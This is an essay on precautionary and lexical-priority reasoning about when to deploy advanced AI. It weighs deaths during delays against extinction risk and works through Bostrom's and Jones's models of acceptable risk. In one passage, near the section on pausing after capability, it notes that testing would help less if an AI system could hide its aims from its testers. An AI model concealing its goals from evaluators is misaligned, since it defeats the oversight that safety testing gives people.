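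But the dangers on the two sides may be unequal. In this example, the first five years of testing remove 180 times as much risk as they add. Manson and Sunstein show that a mere possibility of disaster can't settle the matter, but a steward can still act on evidence that one danger is much larger.

### Which losses are irreversible

Defenders of precaution reply that excessive caution is easier to correct than excessive haste. They accept that each death during a delay is irreversible, but a civilization that waits too long can realize its mistake and deploy AI later. If haste led to extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

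The risk of extinction is a good reason to wait only if the steward uses the time to learn something. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a new AI system would cause extinction, and that five years of testing would expose nine out of ten such systems. If the steward refuses to deploy any system that fails, testing reduces the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. If the tests could not detect dangerous systems, the steward would face the same 10 percent risk five years later, and 40 million people would have died for no benefit.

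Even when waiting is right, correcting the policy later can't help people who have already died. A trustee who has paid the daughter too little can make it up to her only while she is alive. A patient's death in the fourth year of a delay is as permanent as a death in an AI catastrophe. Extinction is still worse, and giving it more weight is justified, because it would kill everyone and end humanity's ability to choose differently.

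Excessive caution can also be hard to recognize. In a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes, Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," and he thought it unfair to mock alarmists when disaster fails to arrive. But if no catastrophe occurs during a pause, people may not know whether the pause prevented one or there was never any danger. A government could take the absence of disaster as a reason to continue the pause indefinitely.

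A delay could become permanent in this way, or because the officials who enforce it want to keep their power. Jonas's remark that people are free only at the first step may apply to institutions that restrain technology as well as to technology. Critics have accused him of supporting tyranny because he suggested that a benign dictatorship might be necessary to impose enough restraint. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, defends him by reading these passages as warnings, meant to persuade people to change voluntarily before force becomes the only option. Even so, a worldwide ban on advanced AI would need inspectors and enforcement in every country, and an organization with that much power might be hard to dissolve.

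If humanity could not reach technological maturity without advanced AI, a permanent ban would cause permanent stagnation, one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. If stagnation were as bad as extinction, and leaving aside deaths during the delay, the first five years of testing would be worthwhile only if the chance of the delay becoming permanent was below about 9 percent. For the last 15 years, the limit would be about 0.1 percent.

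Stagnation is probably much less bad than extinction, because people would still be alive and could live well. If stagnation removed only a tenth of the future's value, deploying now, with a 10 percent chance of losing everything, would be no better than a ban that was certain to last forever, because both have an expected loss of a tenth. The limit for the last 15 years of testing would still be only about 1 percent. The possibility of a permanent delay is therefore a weak objection to a short pause that greatly reduces the risk of extinction, but a serious objection to a long pause that reduces it only slightly.

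### The form of precaution that survives

Asymmetric precaution best withstands these objections as a rule for comparing risks. The rule gives a finite extra weight to catastrophes that nobody could correct. The steward adds up the existential risks under each option, including those that AI might have reduced, and counts deaths during a delay in full. Fears with no evidence behind them get no extra weight.

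This resembles the weaker principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Taleb and colleagues quote. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires balancing. Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that plausible stronger versions are difficult to reconcile with any tradeoff between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A steward who accepts such tradeoffs probably has to give up part of what many people mean by precaution.

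Taleb and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a dangerous activity, and require scientific near-certainty that it is safe. That is too much to ask when waiting is also dangerous. But regulators can still reasonably
 require developers to provide evidence of safety before a first deployment, because developers know the most about their systems. Once testing has removed most of the danger, people who want to wait longer should have to explain what the extra time would achieve. A pause could expire on a fixed date unless the steward renewed it in light of new evidence, which would make it less likely to become permanent.

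The extra weight matters less often than one might expect from the dispute about precaution. Suppose the steward multiplies the expected deaths from a catastrophe by *k*, where *k* = 1 means no extra weight. The first five years of testing save far more people alive today than die because of the delay, so they are worthwhile even when *k* = 1.

The next 15 years of delay would lead to 50 million deaths and save an expected 8 million lives, so for today's people they are worthwhile only if *k* is above 6.25. A steward might set *k* above 1 because they are reasonably averse to the worst outcomes, but a steward who also counts future generations must not use *k* to count their loss twice. If waiting leaves other dangers in place, as in the table of total risks, the last 15 years of delay increase the chance of extinction, and no value of *k* justifies them.

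## Whether strict priority can work when every option carries some risk

A steward who thinks that no finite value of *k* is large enough might give safety lexical priority instead. Philosophers usually illustrate strict priorities with outcomes that are certain. Many of them would let any number of people have a mild headache rather than let one innocent person die. But every option a steward has carries some chance of catastrophe, and a strict priority among outcomes doesn't settle how to rank chances of those outcomes.

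Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this difficulty for absolute moral prohibitions in 2006. In one of their examples, a skier is endangering several people's lives, and someone who could save them by killing him doesn't know whether he means harm. Anyone who holds that it is absolutely wrong to kill a person who endangers others by accident must say how sure the rescuer has to be that the skier is doing it on purpose. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extends the difficulty to every view that gives one thing priority over any amount of another, including Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

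### Huemer's three options

Suppose a steward could release an AI system with a probability *p* of causing an existential catastrophe. Huemer sees three ways to apply a strict priority.

| View | The steward must not release the system, whatever its benefits, if |
|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | *p* is above 0 |
| Maximal tolerance | *p* is 1 |
| Threshold | *p* is above some limit between 0 and 1 |

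Maximal tolerance, which rules out only options that are certain to cause extinction, makes the priority useless. Nobody will ever be certain that an AI system would cause extinction, so the steward could release one with a 99 percent chance of doing so if the benefits in the remaining 1 percent of cases were large enough.

Zero tolerance has the opposite fault. Like Manson's catastrophe principle, it forbids both releasing the system and holding it back, since waiting also carries a risk of catastrophe. Huemer gives the example of an absolute duty to keep promises. Whatever people do, there is some chance they are breaking a promise they have forgotten, so under zero tolerance everything they do is wrong.

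A steward who treats extinction as infinitely bad can't use expected value to rank options that all carry some risk of it, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Deploying now at a 10 percent risk, after five years at 1 percent and after 20 years at 0.9 percent would all be equally bad. Chad Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, calls this the permissiveness problem, because the three options tie for best and the steward may choose any of them. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with several drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. One has a 20 percent chance of killing the patient and another a 1 percent chance, yet if death is infinitely bad, the doctor has no reason to prefer the safer drug. The same problem affects Jonas's infinite loss and the infinite harm in Taleb and colleagues' argument.

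### Always choosing the lowest risk

The natural fix is to always choose the option with the lowest risk, as the steward with lexical priority did in the opening illustration. This rule gives an answer in every case, but benefits matter only when options tie exactly for the lowest risk, which will almost never happen.

Suppose a medical AI system is ready for release and would save 5 million patients in its first year. It carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and another year of checks would lower that risk by one in a trillion. Strict priority requires the steward to order the checks and let the patients die. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, so the steward gives up 625 million lives for each life the checks are expected to save. Even counting future generations, that reduction would justify a delay of only about nine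 hours at the rate Bostrom calculated.

A defender might reply that nobody can measure risks so finely, and that the steward should treat options as tied when their risks are close. But two plans can each tie with a third without tying with each other. Suppose the steward ignores any difference smaller than 0.1 percentage points. A plan with a 1 percent risk then ties with one at 1.09 percent, which ties with one at 1.18 percent, and after 100 such steps the risk is 10 percent. If each plan saves a few more patients than the one before it, the steward will prefer the later plan at every step, but will still prefer the 1 percent plan to the 10 percent plan.

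Choosing the lowest risk would also leave little money for anything except safety. Huemer points out that if great art took strict priority over relieving poverty, all charity would go to art, because almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training and pay. Similarly, a steward in charge of a hospital budget could fund treatment only for patients whose recovery made extinction less likely. The rest of the budget would have to go to AI safety research, asteroid tracking or pandemic shelters for as long as another dollar could reduce the risk of extinction at all.

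### Two releases under a 1 percent limit

A threshold avoids both extremes, but what it allows can depend on whether risks are judged separately or together. Suppose the steward must refuse any release with a risk above 1 percent, but may weigh benefits against risk below that limit. Each of two systems has an independent 0.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each would save enough lives to give the steward good reason to release it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe after both releases is 0.994 × 0.994, or about 98.8 percent. Releasing both therefore carries a risk of about 1.2 percent, which is over the limit even though each release alone is under it.

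Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong." If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it should be right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when doing one thing makes the other wrong. For example, a bomb disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. Once she has cut the red wire, it is no longer right to cut the blue one. The two AI systems don't affect each other in that way.

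The verdict therefore depends on how the steward counts acts. The steward may release the systems on successive days but not all together. A developer whose product carried a 2.4 percent risk might stay within the limit by splitting the launch into four stages with independent risks of 0.6 percent each.

The choice can also depend on whether the steward assesses safety projects separately or together. Suppose a safety project takes strict priority over hospitals only if it reduces the risk by at least one percentage point. If two projects would each reduce it by 0.6 points, the steward might choose the hospitals when assessing each project separately, but choose the projects when assessing them together.

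A fixed limit also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. If the steward can choose only between a 3 percent risk and an 8 percent risk, a 1 percent limit forbids both and provides no reason to prefer the safer one. Lee-Stronach compares this to a person who must play Russian roulette on someone else with either five bullets or six. Both are wrong, but five bullets at least leave the victim a chance. Lee-Stronach later shows in *Morality, Uncertainty* that, whatever the limit, these faults affect any rule that allows some risks and forbids others based only on each act's own risk, without comparing it with the alternatives.

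One reply to Jackson and Smith applies the limit to each person instead of each act. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued in 2008 that if only individuals have rights, a doctor may treat two patients when neither faces too great a risk, even if the chance of harming at least one of them is above the limit. Huemer objects that a soldier with a 10 percent limit would then be allowed to destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, since each inhabitant would face only a 10 percent risk, but not to shoot one man who had a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent. The reply also doesn't help with extinction, because both AI systems threaten the same 8 billion people, and every one of them faces the full 1.2 percent.

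### A limit on total risk over time

The steward could instead limit the combined risk of everything released over some period, so dividing a launch into stages would no longer help. After one release at 0.6 percent, only about 0.4 percentage points would remain under the limit, so the steward could not release the other system until the period ended.

Huemer argues that such limits become absurd over long sequences of acts. Suppose courts may run no more than a 1 percent risk of ever punishing an innocent person. Even if each defendant they convicted had only a one-in-100,000 chance of being innocent, they would almost certainly punish an innocent person over a million convictions, so the limit would in effect forbid criminal trials.

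This objection is weaker against a limit on extinction risk. A large society that holds trials will make some mistakes, and it survives them. Extinction could happen only once, and people might be able to keep its total probability low by releasing few dangerous systems.

Huemer also asks whose acts should count toward the limit. If the limit covers everyone, one company's release can make another company's later release wrong. If each developer has its own limit, every new developer adds to the total risk. For extinction, a shared limit makes more sense, but somebody would need the authority to divide it among developers.

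The period a limit covers also matters. It could be a century or, as in some proposals for AI, a month. If the limit covered all future time, the yearly risk would have to keep falling. Other dangers could also use up the limit before the steward released anything. If they again came to 0.02 percent a year, they alone would add up to about 2 percent over a century. The steward would then have no acceptable option, just as under zero tolerance, unless the limit covered only the risk that AI added.

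### The continuity axiom

Strict priority also conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms choose as if they were maximizing the expected value of a single quantity, called utility. One of these axioms, *continuity*, requires that for any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, there is some probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain.

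For the steward, the best outcome might be survival with cures that save 100 million lives, the middle one survival without those cures, and the worst one extinction. A steward who counted only deaths among today's 8 billion people would find the gamble as good as the safe option when the risk of extinction was 1.25 percent. If the steward counted extinction as a million times worse than those deaths alone, this break-even risk would fall to one in 80 million. It would keep falling as the weight on extinction grew, but would stay above zero for any finite weight. Under lexical priority, no probability satisfies the axiom, because any chance of extinction makes the gamble worse than the safe option.

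Supporters of continuity appeal to everyday behavior. Many people would refuse any lottery in which they might win $10 or die, however small the chance of death, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Smith replies that these choices may differ in ways that expected utility theory can't represent, so using the theory to show that they are equivalent would be circular.

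A steward who gives up continuity but keeps the other axioms can still rank options consistently, using an ordered list of numbers instead of a single scale. The loss is mostly practical. The steward can no longer state how many lives saved by cures would justify a given risk, or revise that number if it gives unacceptable results, and a tiny error in estimating a risk can reverse a decision about millions of lives.

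### Ranked values with a cutoff

Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) defends strict priority using ordered lists of this kind. In its example, an official has to decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. She thinks pedestrians' lives take strict priority over passengers' satisfaction, so she gives each outcome one score for safety and another for satisfaction. She compares the expected safety scores and looks at satisfaction only to break ties. Because the scores are finite, a 10 percent chance of deaths is worse than a 1 percent chance, which solves the permissiveness problem.

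But small risks still dominate her decision. In one version, raising the limit carries a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units of safety, an expected loss of 1. Keeping the lower limit carries a 45 percent chance of losing 2 units, an expected loss of 0.9, so she must keep it, however much passengers would enjoy going faster. Lee-Stronach therefore lets her ignore any possibility that is sufficiently unlikely compared with the most likely one. If the cutoff is odds of 1 to 99, she can ignore the one-in-1,000 chance, treat the higher limit as perfectly safe, and adopt it.

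Applied to the steward's original three options, different cutoffs give very different results.

| Odds below which the steward ignores a catastrophe | Options that count as safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | None | Wait 20 years |
| 1 to 99 | 20 years | Wait 20 years |
| 1 to 49 | 5 years and 20 years | Wait 5 years |
| 1 to 8 | All three | Deploy now |

The steward chooses the option with the greatest benefit among those whose risks are small enough to ignore, or the option with the lowest risk if none qualify. This is a reasonable policy, but the choice now depends mostly on something very close to a risk ceiling.

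Lee-Stronach would set the probability below which a risk can be ignored at whatever level would give the best expected results as a general rule, given the stakes, the quality of people's information and the time they have. For extinction, that seems to favor a very low cutoff. Ignoring remote possibilities saves an official from investigating every far-fetched theory, but a steward who has already estimated a risk doesn't make anyone safer by leaving it out of the decision.

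The counting problem also returns. Suppose the steward releases both systems, each with a 0.6 percent chance of failure. If the steward lists the two failures separately, both have odds below 1 to 99 and are ignored. If the steward lists the failure of at least one system as a single possibility, its odds are about 1 to 83, so it still counts. Lee-Stronach accepts that a strict priority doesn't settle which description to use. He suggests that an official may care only about the chance that a danger such as a nuclear disaster happens in any way, which seems right for extinction.

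In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach also gives a moral reason for ranking values, which is that doing good may have value only if nobody did wrong to achieve it. This is plausible in his main example, in which people torture a child to make a whole society happier. It is much less plausible for small risks, because a cure is just as good for the patient whether or not the system that discovered it had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe.

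### An upper limit on the value of cures

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend strict priorities within orthodox expected utility theory, which lets them keep continuity. As Smith explains the idea, each extra headache could add less badness than the one before. If one headache counts as 1, two as 1½, three as 1¾ and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a death that counts as 2 is worse than any number of headaches.

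The value of cures could have an upper limit in the same way. Let *C* be that limit and *L* the loss from extinction. No number of cures can then justify adding an extinction risk of *C*/*L* or more.

| Loss from extinction | Added risk that no number of cures can justify |
|---|---|
| 2 times *C* | 50 percentage points |
| 10 times *C* | 10 percentage points |
| 100 times *C* | 1 percentage point |
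| 1,000 times *C* | 0.1 percentage points |

This can protect humanity from risks of several percent. If *L* is 100 times *C*, the steward will never skip the first five years of testing, which reduce the risk by nine percentage points, but may skip the last 15 if enough lives are at stake. However, the protection depends entirely on the ratio of *L* to *C*. If *L* is only twice *C*, a steward could never choose certain extinction for the sake of cures, but enough cures could justify a 40 percent risk. Safety has strict priority only when the outcomes are certain, and they never are for a steward.

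Smith objects that this approach gives different weight to different people's wellbeing. Suppose each new cure would save 10 million patients. If the first were worth half of *C*, the next a quarter, and so on, the seventh would count for one sixty-fourth as much as the first, though its patients would be just as ill.

The approach also faces the counting problem. Suppose *L* is 100 times *C*, and each of the two systems would on its own bring cures worth 0.7*C*. Releasing either one gains 0.7*C* for an expected loss of 0.6*C*. Releasing both gains less than *C* for an expected loss of about 1.2*C*. A steward who judged each release in isolation would therefore release both, for a net expected loss. Lee-Stronach grants that the defense needs a principled account of whether to judge single acts or whole sequences.

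### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith's model combines ranked values with negligible risks, but he thinks a low probability is the wrong test of what is negligible. Suppose ten of 10 million identical-looking pills are poisoned, the rest would cure a friend's headache, and people may ignore any outcome less likely than one in 5 million. If giving the friend a poisoned pill counts as a single outcome, its chance is one in a million and nobody may ignore it. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, so people may ignore all ten. If the harmless pills are divided up as well, every outcome falls below the cutoff and people have no basis for a decision. Lee-Stronach's use of odds prevents every outcome from being ignored, but Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

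Smith would instead let people ignore outcomes that are *abnormal*, meaning they would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal accident on a short trip to the pharmacy, something must explain it, such as a pedestrian who ran into the road. If a person picks a pill at random and it is poisoned, no special explanation is needed. People may therefore ignore the accident but not the poison, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. Listing the poisoned pills separately doesn't make any of them abnormal, and Smith proves that the verdicts stop changing once the outcomes are divided finely enough.

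It is hard to say whether a catastrophe caused by AI would be abnormal. If developers don't understand how a system works and know that similar systems have pursued harmful goals, a catastrophe might need no special explanation. The steward could not then ignore it, however improbable it was, and would have to choose the option with the lowest risk, even if the risks differed by only one in a trillion. If the system had passed every test, a catastrophe might well need a special explanation, and the steward could then ignore even a 5 percent chance of it.

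Smith is troubled that his model can classify a likely outcome as negligible. He suggests a stricter standard when the stakes are high, and notes that the model allows people to ignore abnormal outcomes but doesn't require it. But the problem gets worse with repetition. In the model, an outcome that could come about in several ways is as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. Suppose a steward releases 1,000 systems, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them would be abnormal enough to ignore. The steward could then also ignore the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, even though that chance would be 99.8 percent if each system carried an independent risk of 0.6 percent. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that accounts based on normality are unacceptable in any theory of how people should make decisions.

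### Strict priority at several percent

These defenses show that strict priority can be consistent, which Jackson, Michael Smith and Huemer had doubted. But they are largely designed to let people ignore risks as small as those of a short drive. A 5 percent chance of extinction is far above any cutoff a careful steward would use, so a steward with ranked values would have to choose the lowest risk available. Suppose deploying a system now carries a 5 percent risk of extinction and saves 100 million lives, while waiting lowers the risk to 4.99 percent. The steward must wait, letting 100 million people die to prevent 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today. The interests of future generations might justify that choice, but strict priority would require it even if there were no future generations to consider.

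A defender of strict priority can answer that real choices are seldom so close, and that strict priority gives the right answer when testing would cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. But a large finite weight gives the same answer in that case. Huemer proposes that if the certainty of a catastrophe has weight *W*, a probability *p* of it should have weight *p* × *W*. Two releases that each carry a 0.6 percent risk then count for about as much as one with a 1.2 percent risk, however the steward divides them, and a one-in-a-trillion difference in risk counts for very little unless *W* is enormous.

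A steward also doesn't need to give extinction infinite weight to rule out large risks, because cures for people alive today can save at most 8 billion lives. If extinction is 100 times as bad as 8 billion deaths, the expected harm of adding one percentage point of extinction risk equals the benefit of saving everyone now alive. No cure for people alive today could then justify adding more than one percentage point.

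## What people alive today would accept for themselves

That limit depends on treating extinction as 100 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Income beneficiaries who cared only about themselves would have no reason to give extinction that extra weight, and they might gain far more from AI than cures for particular diseases. If AI could stop people from aging, a successful launch might give everyone who survived it centuries of extra life. Several models estimate how much risk such people should accept, and some of the estimates are surprisingly high.

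### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out the future generations that were central to his 2003 argument and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence. He compares building it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The operation might kill her, but without it she has perhaps a few months to live, and if it succeeds she will have many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

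His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. It uses these quantities:

- *m₀* is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and *m₁* is the chance after a successful launch.
- *q₀* is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence, and *q₁* is the quality after a successful launch.
- *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone.

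Someone whose chance of dying is *m* every year can expect to live 1/*m* more years. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth *q₀*/*m₀*, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q₁*/*m₁*. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q₀m₁*)/(*q₁m₀*)

Bostrom sets *m₀* at 1/40, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He sets *m₁* at 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. If the quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

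| Years expected after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Even if AI added only 20 years to the average life, people who wanted to live as long as possible would accept a risk of extinction of up to one in three. But this limit applies only when the alternative is never launching AI. A patient who prefers a dangerous operation to none should still postpone it if a much better surgeon will be available next month.

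### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. The risk starts at some level, and safety work removes a fixed fraction of what remains each year. If *p* is the risk that remains after *t* years, a person who waits that long can expect to live

(1 − e^(−*m₀t*))/*m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p*)/*m₁*

years. The part before the plus sign counts the years lived while waiting. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

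If *g* is the fraction of the risk that safety work removes each year, let *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*)

If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and they should launch at a risk of 19 percent. If it removes half the risk each year, they should launch at 3.4 percent. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

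| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

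Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If safety work removes 1 percent of a 50 percent risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but in the model 2.5 percent of people die in that year. If it removes 90 percent each year, a 50 percent risk falls to 0.5 percent in two years, and waiting longer can reduce it very little. Long delays make sense in the model when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

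The model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay, because it gives everyone the same chance of dying every year. If people have an average of 40 years left, that chance is one in 40, which would mean 200 million deaths next year among 8 billion people. The actual rate is 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the population. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years, so most of their deaths will come later.

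If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, using the actual death rate lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, they should wait about 11 years instead of eight months.

Using the actual death rate also reverses the choice between deploying now and testing for five years in the earlier illustration, where testing cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. With Bostrom's death rate, people can expect 1,260 years if the steward deploys now and 1,228 if it tests first. With the actual death rate, testing raises the expectation to about 1,338 years. This holds even if a successful launch would have saved almost everyone who dies during the five years, not just the 40 million assumed before.

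### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom also considers people who care less about years that are further away. With a discount of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years now, and the 40 years people can expect anyway are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the life they already expect, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk worth taking rather than never launching drops from 97 to 44 percent.

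The next table shows how this and two other changes affect the delay when safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
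| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risking their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

If life would be better after the launch, people have a reason to launch sooner. If it would be good enough, discounting would also favor an earlier launch, because impatient people would dislike waiting for it. But no improvement, however large, justifies an immediate launch in every case, because people who expect a wonderful life also want to survive the launch to enjoy it.

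Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and the last row takes this into account. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a life then multiplies its value by about 1.67, which is not enough to make up for an even chance of death. He finds that this caution lengthens the delays without changing the overall pattern.

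### Hurrying to the capability, then pausing

In practice, safety progress won't be steady. Until someone builds an AI system capable enough for the launch, researchers can study only weaker ones. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once the real system exists, because researchers can examine it directly and use its abilities in their work. He assumes that this burst lasts weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns.

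A month of waiting therefore adds the most safety just after the system exists and before anyone deploys it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for a few months or years. If decision makers can also control the earlier phase, speeding it up is often best because the burst of safety progress then starts sooner.

Adding safety tests replaces the fixed delay with a policy that depends on the results. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk of killing everyone, so a system with a 20 percent risk would still pass four times out of five. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing.

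This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes and nobody has yet observed. The burst would be much smaller if the system could hide its aims from its testers. The plan also requires developers who have raced to build the system to stop just when launching it would benefit them most. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he also says that any current lead is only a few months and that it is unclear who has it. A government pause could last longer, though it might push the work into military or secret programs.

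### Wealth and longer lives

Bostrom's high limits come mostly from the extra centuries of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones considers what people should risk for wealth alone. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year people use it. He admits he made up the risk figure, and he chose a high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

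Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of using the AI is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*. In the United States, a year of life is estimated to be worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* starts at about 6. If *g* is 10 percent and *δ* is 1 percent, the first year raises consumption by 10 percent, and its risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent. But as people grow richer, they get less from each extra dollar and have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

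How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total wellbeing cannot exceed a fixed limit.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
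|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the loss in the first year is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and the gain is only 10 percent, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever their coefficient.

The upper limit on wellbeing explains the sharp change between the first two rows. If today's average consumption is 1 and the coefficient is 2, wellbeing at consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and could never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to what people already have. They should accept at most a one-in-seven chance (about 14 percent) of losing everything in exchange for that gain. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring some of the gain anyway, which lowers the highest risk they should accept to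 about 7 percent.

Jones calculates such limits for a risk that people take once, with and without longer lives. Halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate unlimited wealth | Growth of 10% and a halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
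| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer because the gain, like the loss, is then in years of life. A rich person may barely notice another million dollars, but an extra year in good health is still a whole year of life. Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing because it implies that people would accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited wealth. If he is right, growth alone could not justify a steward taking a 10 percent risk of extinction on behalf of people alive today. The steward would also have to show that AI would make their lives much longer.

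These limits don't come purely from self-interest, because Jones also counts people born later, at a discount. With a coefficient of 2 and unlimited wealth, lowering that discount reduces the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length. But if the death rate halves, lowering the discount raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

This result is a poor guide for a steward who can wait, because later generations could have the longer lives even if AI arrived 20 years late. Jones grants that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing. In 2025 Houlden reported an error in the original code. After correction, pausing was optimal in cases where it had not appeared to be.

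### What present people should pay for safety

People alive today could also spend money on reducing the risk, and Jones (2025) considers how much they should spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

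In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending the equivalent of a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Even people who give no weight to future generations should then spend 15.8 percent of output a year. If the risk is only 0.5 percent, they should spend 8.3 percent.

Nobody knows how much such spending would reduce the risk, so Jones varies this and the other assumptions over a wide range. The best level of spending averages more than 8 percent of output and is at least 1 percent in most cases. It is zero mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. A steward could act on a spending level more easily than on a launch date, because the income and remainder beneficiaries both gain from effective safety work, though the income beneficiaries pay for it.

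### The old, the young and the poor

People alive today don't all have the same interest in when AI is launched. In Bostrom's timing model, the best time for each person depends heavily on their chance of dying soon. The table applies his formula to different people, assuming safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year.

| Yearly chance of dying | Risk at which launching becomes best |
|---|---|
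| 10% | 48% |
| 2.5% | 19% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.07% | close to zero |

A very sick person might want a launch that had almost an even chance of killing everyone. In the model, a successful launch lowers people's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Someone who is already that young and healthy loses almost nothing by waiting until she starts to age, unless she expects life after the launch to be much better.

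The risk people should accept also depends on their income, although rich and poor would face the same risk. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, a person with half the average American consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent for growth of 10 percent. Someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent.

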